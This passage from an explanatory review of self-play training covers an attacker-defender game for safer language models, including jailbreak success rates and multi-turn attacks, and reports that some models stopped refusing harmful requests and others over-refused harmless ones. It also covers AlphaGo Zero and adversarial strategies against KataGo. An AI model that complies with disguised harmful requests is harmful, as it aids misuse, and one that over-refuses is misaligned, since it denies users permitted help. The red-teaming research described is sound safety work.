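Self-play can also make models safer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) describes a game in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites an existing request to disguise it, and the defender responds. A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the request and the response are each harmful and whether the defender refused.

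The defender is rewarded for giving a harmless response, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker is rewarded when the defender fails. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything will lose points. The attacker is also rewarded for keeping a request's original intent, which discourages it from turning a harmless request into a harmful one. This is not a closed loop, because the starting requests and the judge come from outside.

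Liu and colleagues trained five instruction-following models, including a Llama model with its safety training deliberately removed. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after self-play. The last column gives the AlpacaEval 2 score, which measures general chat quality.

| Model | Plain requests (HarmBench) | Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | Chat quality |
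|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.2 → 2.0 | 86.6 → 53.9 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.3 → 4.4 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.6 → 1.0 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3 → 4.4 | 67.5 → 21.4 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 74.7 → 4.8 | 99.1 → 24.0 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

Safety on HarmBench improved with this game but declined with Absolute Zero, so self-play alone doesn't make a model unsafe. But the game rewards safety and keeps harmful requests in the training data, and Absolute Zero does neither, so the comparison doesn't show whether the correctness reward or forgetting causes the decline.

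Disguised requests still succeeded often. X-Teaming, a more persistent method in which other models plan an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded even more often. It worked against the 14B model 76% of the time before training and 66% afterward.

Self-play reduced successful attacks more than defender-only training did, mostly on disguised requests. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the 14B model, using a fixed set of attacks for the defender-only training. Disguised WildJailbreak requests succeeded 50.5% of the time after defender-only training and 37.2% after self-play. Plain HarmBench requests succeeded at almost the same rate, 1.1% and 1.0%.

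When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks came to rely on a single tactic, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A defender that learns to resist one attack pushes the attacker to try others. But R-Zero's proposer became repetitive even though its solver kept improving, so a changing opponent may not prevent collapse without the varied starting requests that Liu and colleagues supplied.

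The results in the table also depended on training the models, alongside the game, on 30,000 ordinary requests with answers written by the original model. Without the ordinary requests, the 14B model's chat score fell from 36.9 to 21.0, though it resisted disguised requests better. Defender-only training without them caused a similar drop, to 22.5, so playing both roles was not the main cause. The chat score stayed high, at 37.7, when self-play skipped both the ordinary requests and the private reasoning before each move. But skipping the private reasoning made the Llama models refuse far too many harmless requests.

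Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender would be safe against every attack if the game reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A plain refusal scores zero in this game, so the defender can always score at least zero. At equilibrium the attacker has already picked the requests that lower the defender's score most, so no other request can push it below zero. The guarantee covers only what the judge recognizes as unsafe, and training may never reach an equilibrium. The success rates in the table show that these models were still far from equilibrium.

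### Losing safety while performance improves

Safety can decline well before performance does, so weakened safety is not just a symptom of collapse. The four released Absolute Zero models that became less safe also gained between 7 and 13 points on average in coding and mathematics. Safety fell throughout the 200-step runs, while Zhao and colleagues found that the 7B and 14B models were still improving at their practiced tasks beyond step 200.

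The two problems could still share a cause. Training can eliminate a rare but correct way of solving a problem because it never appears in the samples, and refusals could disappear for the same reason. If so, refusals would probably disappear sooner, because a mathematics training loop gives the model some practice at solving problems but almost none at refusing.

Stopping training at the best accuracy limits the damage from a performance collapse, but it would not prevent a loss of safety. The Absolute Zero model with the highest score could be one of the least safe. If performance does collapse, a high safety score can be misleading. A model that answers 1 to every question, as happened in one experiment with majority votes, would look perfectly safe on HarmBench.

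Researchers therefore need to track accuracy, refusals of harmful requests and useful answers to harmless ones in the same run. The experiment with isolated agents tracked safety for 20 rounds but reported no reasoning scores. Wang and colleagues tracked accuracy past its peak in 15-round runs. Adding safety tests to such runs would show whether, once a model starts to get worse at everything else, safety falls faster, levels off or only appears to recover.

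## How self-play in Go differs

Self-play's best-known success is in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Its performance did not decline during training the way R-Zero's did. Several features of Go help explain the difference, but Go programs trained this way also have serious weaknesses.

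### AlphaGo Zero step by step

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program with a single neural network. For any board position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network suggests moves for the current position.
2. A tree search explores where those moves could lead, using 1,600 trials, and produces its own probabilities, which usually favor stronger moves.
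3. The program picks a move using the search's probabilities and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. The network trains to match the search's probabilities and to predict the winner. The new network then guides the search in later games.

Each trial in the search follows one possible continuation of the game, always choosing the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N).

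Q is the average result of earlier trials with that move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of trials that have used it, T is the total number of trials for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. When a trial reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there, and the search includes this estimate in the averages for the moves that led to it. At first the search mostly tries moves to which the network gave a high probability. As trials accumulate, their results count for more.

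Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After 100 trials, the search has tried A 80 times with an average result of 0.1, and B 20 times with an average of 0.3. With c = 1, A scores about 0.20 and B about 0.40, so the search tries B next. If B keeps doing well and ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 trials, the search gives it a probability of 0.75. Training then raises the network's probability for B from 0.2 toward 0.75.

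In full, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is 1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost, v is the network's estimate of the result, π is the search's probability for each move, and p is the network's. In the example, the second part of the formula falls from 1.26 to 0.56 if the network fully adopts the search's probabilities.

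AlphaGo Zero also had a safeguard that many language-model loops lack. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it only if the new network won more than 55% of them. A network that was no better would pass by luck only about 2% of the time. R-Zero continued with its latest weights, even when they had become worse.

Silver and colleagues ran the training twice, with a larger network the second time.

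| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Network size | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Result of a 100-game match | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games, had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly in its shorter run, without the forgetting or oscillation that earlier research had suggested. That run lasted about 200 iterations of 25,000 games each, roughly the number of rounds in the longest Lean experiment.

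### A teacher stronger than the player

The fully trained AlphaGo Zero was far stronger with search than without it. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Taken literally, the gap implies odds of more than 100,000 to one in favor of the version with search. Without search, the network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

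The network can therefore always learn from a stronger player, which is the same network with search. As the network improves, it gives the search better suggestions, so the search gets stronger too. Search probably gave a smaller advantage during training than in the games used for the ratings, because it had about 0.4 seconds per move instead of 5.

R-Zero's majority vote is also usually better than a single answer, but it can only choose among answers the model already gives. In Go, search can find that a move the network gave a low probability leads to a strong position.

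The search can still be wrong, because most trials end with the network's own estimate rather than a finished game. The results of completed games correct those estimates over time, whereas R-Zero has no way to correct a wrong answer that the model gives most often.

The Lean loops come closer to AlphaGo Zero. If a solver finds one valid proof in 32 attempts, that proof is better than its typical attempt, so training on it should help. But when all 32 fail, the solver gets no example to learn from. AlphaGo Zero's search provides move probabilities to train on in every position, even in games the player loses.

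Imitating people would have improved the network less. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. A loop like SPIN, which imitates fixed reference answers, has the same limitation as the network trained on human games.

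Search is a plausible reason Go training kept improving, but the ratings don't prove it. They measure how much search helps a finished player, not how far the network would have progressed without search during training. The R-Zero and Absolute Zero experiments didn't include a comparable search, so they don't show whether it would prevent a stall.

### Other advantages of Go

The rules of Go decide every game exactly. Exact results matter, since Shafayat and colleagues' model kept improving with true answers but collapsed with majority votes. But they aren't enough, since Lin's models collapsed and the Lean loops slowed down despite reliable checks.

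The rules of Go are also fixed, so a player can't win by making the game trivial. A proposer, however, can repeat old problems, write artificially complicated theorems or, without a strict task filter, write programs whose output nobody could predict. R-Diverse and Pu and colleagues' strict filter both helped, which is some evidence that this difference matters, but those experiments improved the generated problems rather than comparing them with a single fixed task like Go.

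Self-play in Go also adjusts difficulty automatically. A copy of the current player is always an even match, so the program doesn't need a proposer to estimate what is hard enough. Pu and colleagues' loop, by contrast, ran short of useful problems.

AlphaGo Zero only has to be good at the game it practices. It also starts with random weights, so it has no earlier abilities to lose. A language model starts with many abilities, and researchers usually test it on problems unlike those it practiced. These differences could plausibly explain why some scores fall while others rise, and why models that practice only mathematics or code may stop refusing harmful requests. Testing this would require comparing training runs that differ only in whether the model has other abilities to lose.

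Finally, Go games are easy to generate in large numbers. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million of them, while R-Zero's proposer wrote 8,000 candidate questions per round. But a large number of attempts doesn't guarantee steady progress, since Self-Guided Self-Play still slowed down after millions of attempts at proofs. The comparison is rough because a proof attempt and a game of Go aren't equivalent units.

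### Strange strategies that beat strong programs

AlphaGo Zero's ratings measure how well it plays against ordinary opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for opponents that would make KataGo fail. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and it trains in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against a version with enough search to be superhuman. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

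The adversary wins with a surprisingly crude strategy. It lets KataGo form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo fails to detect the threat. The adversary loses to amateurs, but human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat KataGo consistently without computer help. Winning by ordinary play is much harder. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo became the first professional to win an official game against KataGo in July 2026, with a two-stone head start.

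In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developers had already adopted the first, starting some of the program's practice games from positions like those in the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of alternating attack and defense. For the third, they built a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of network.

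| Defended program | Positions it searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers. The one that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its target, but it won only 4% when the target searched 4,096 positions. The defenses made attacks harder, and each defended program usually beat the attacks it had practiced against, but none learned a general rule for recognizing a ring in danger, which people find easy to do.

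Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play itself may be responsible. A player that faces only copies of itself meets opponents with the same misjudgments, so neither side exposes them. Chauhan and colleagues found a similar problem in language models, where a proposer and a solver that shared a false belief kept reinforcing it. But Tseng and colleagues have ruled out only one type of network as the cause. They can't tell whether the cause is self-play or deep learning in general without a Go program of similar strength trained another way.

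Programs trained by self-play can also miss good moves without an attacker. Silver and colleagues were surprised by how late AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, long capturing sequences that beginners pick up early. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that a later program, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled them.

Self-play can be measured more exactly in a different board game, where a program can calculate the perfect moves. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports that self-play learned to make the winning moves on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards. It matched the perfect move 60.9% of the time on 9-by-10 boards and 47.4% of the time on 10-by-11 boards. The rules determined every result exactly on all four boards, so combining exact results with search doesn't guarantee perfect play.

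### When each version beats the last

Self-play normally treats a win against the previous version as progress. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this assumes a player who beats the latest version would also beat all the earlier ones. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the current player always chooses rock, the next learns to choose paper, the one after that scissors, and the next rock again. Each new version wins every game against the one before it and would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, yet after three updates the player is back where it started.

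This happens less readily in games like Go, where both players see the whole board. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports proofs that self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in such games when one player's gain is the other's loss. In poker and many other games, it may cycle between strategies instead. But the proofs describe idealized training, and even Go has cycles in practice: the ring strategy beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the ring strategy.

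One remedy is to practice against many different players. In rock-paper-scissors, no move does better than another against an equal mix of all three, so a player facing that mix has no reason to keep switching from one move to the next. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included earlier versions of its players and others that specialized in finding weaknesses.

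R-Diverse similarly includes old questions in the solver's training, but the small benefit might come just from less forgetting. That benefit doesn't establish that proposers and solvers cycle, although a proposer could plausibly return to an old type of problem once the solver had forgotten how to solve it.

### Is Go open-ended?

People sometimes describe self-play as open-ended, meaning that it could keep producing something new. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define a system as open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer.

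Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after studying the first t items. The items are novel if, for any t and any later item T, there is an even later item T′ such that

L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

They are learnable if studying more of them always helps, so that

L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

For example, suppose the items are successive versions of a Go program. After studying ten versions, an observer predicts the moves of version 20 with an error of 2 and those of version 30 with an error of 3, so the later version is more novel. If studying five more versions reduces the error for version 20 to 1.5, the program is also learnable. Television static is not novel in this sense, because once the observer knows that it is random, later static is no harder to predict.

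Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding winning moves that professionals considered unlikely, and people could improve by studying them. They also point out that its discoveries are limited to Go, so it can't produce new science or technology.

AlphaGo can't be open-ended forever, though, because Go has an enormous but finite number of positions, and a program that played perfectly could not improve. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling a system finitely open-ended if it meets the definition only for a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned many tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its new abilities became rarer after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this slowdown to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network.

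A network of fixed size should also limit a Go program eventually, because it can store only so much. AlphaGo Zero's two runs don't show when that happens, because the second used both a larger network and much more training. KataGo beat two other leading programs after only 513 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), and it was stronger still after more than 15,000. Go programs can thus improve for a long time, but KataGo's history doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer training and how much from changes to the program.

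The definition also doesn't require improvement. Successive players could play in new, learnable ways while getting worse at the game, so measuring novelty can't replace testing ability.

### Language models that play games

The closest direct test is to have language models play games against themselves. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple bargaining game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The game program gave 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This approach has exact results, fixed rules and an evenly matched opponent, but no tree search.

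Some games favor one side, so SPIRAL compares each result with the average for that game and side. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses 40%, that player's average reward is 0.2, so a win counts as +0.8 and a loss as −1.2. For the second player, whose average is −0.2, a win counts for more (+1.2) and a loss for less (−0.8).

Mathematics scores rose even though the training included no mathematics problems. The table shows averages over eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For the third column, the team trained the models to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

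| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Ordinary training on 12,000 mathematics problems with known answers raised the 4B model's average to 46.0, and playing games did almost as well. Playing games after the mathematics training raised the average to 47.9.

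It is less clear that the games taught the models to reason in new ways. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two models that already had more training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Much of the base models' gains may have come from learning to use existing abilities and finish answers properly. Liu and colleagues argue that the models carried over habits from the games, such as case-by-case reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 look for these habits in game transcripts and mathematics solutions, and case-by-case reasoning was about equally common in both by the end of training. That fits their explanation, but doesn't prove that the games produced the habit or that the habit raised the scores.

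SPIRAL also tested whether the opponent needs to improve. When the 4B model trained only on Kuhn poker, self-play raised its average score to 43.4. Training against a fixed Gemini model left it at 33.4, slightly below its starting score, and a fixed Mistral model reduced it to 29.6. Training against an adapting opponent worked much better, at least in this game.

The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, and Liu and colleagues believe that it learned to exploit Gemini's fixed habits instead of reasoning better. But Gemini still won or drew more than a third of the games, so it hadn't become too easy an opponent. The early losses may have been just as damaging, because a player that always loses gets no signal about which of its moves were better.

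Exact results and a matched opponent weren't enough to keep training stable. When the team removed the separate averages for each side, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its math score fell from 35% to 12% around step 150. With the averages, training stayed stable for all 400 steps.

Even then, improvement began to level off with extended training, according to Liu and colleagues, who chose 400 steps after checking when training converged. They don't report a later collapse. The games may partly explain the plateau. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so they would learn nothing more from playing it. Go is far too complex for a program to run out of things to learn so quickly.

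A larger supply of games might help. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new games, then expanded these and SPIRAL's original three into 336 variants. The model could write the rules for legal moves and who wins, but not the code that assigns rewards. A second model then wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the system rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different results. This catches mistakes that would be missed by only checking whether the code runs.

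Qwen3-4B-Base first learned by imitating games that the larger Qwen3-32B had played against itself, which raised its average score over 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9, so almost 90% of the total gain came from the larger model's games. The greater variety of games helped modestly. With the same amount of imitation data from only SPIRAL's three games, the model reached 60.6. As in AlphaGo Zero, a stronger player provided most of the examples to learn from, but here that player was a separate model that didn't improve alongside the smaller one.
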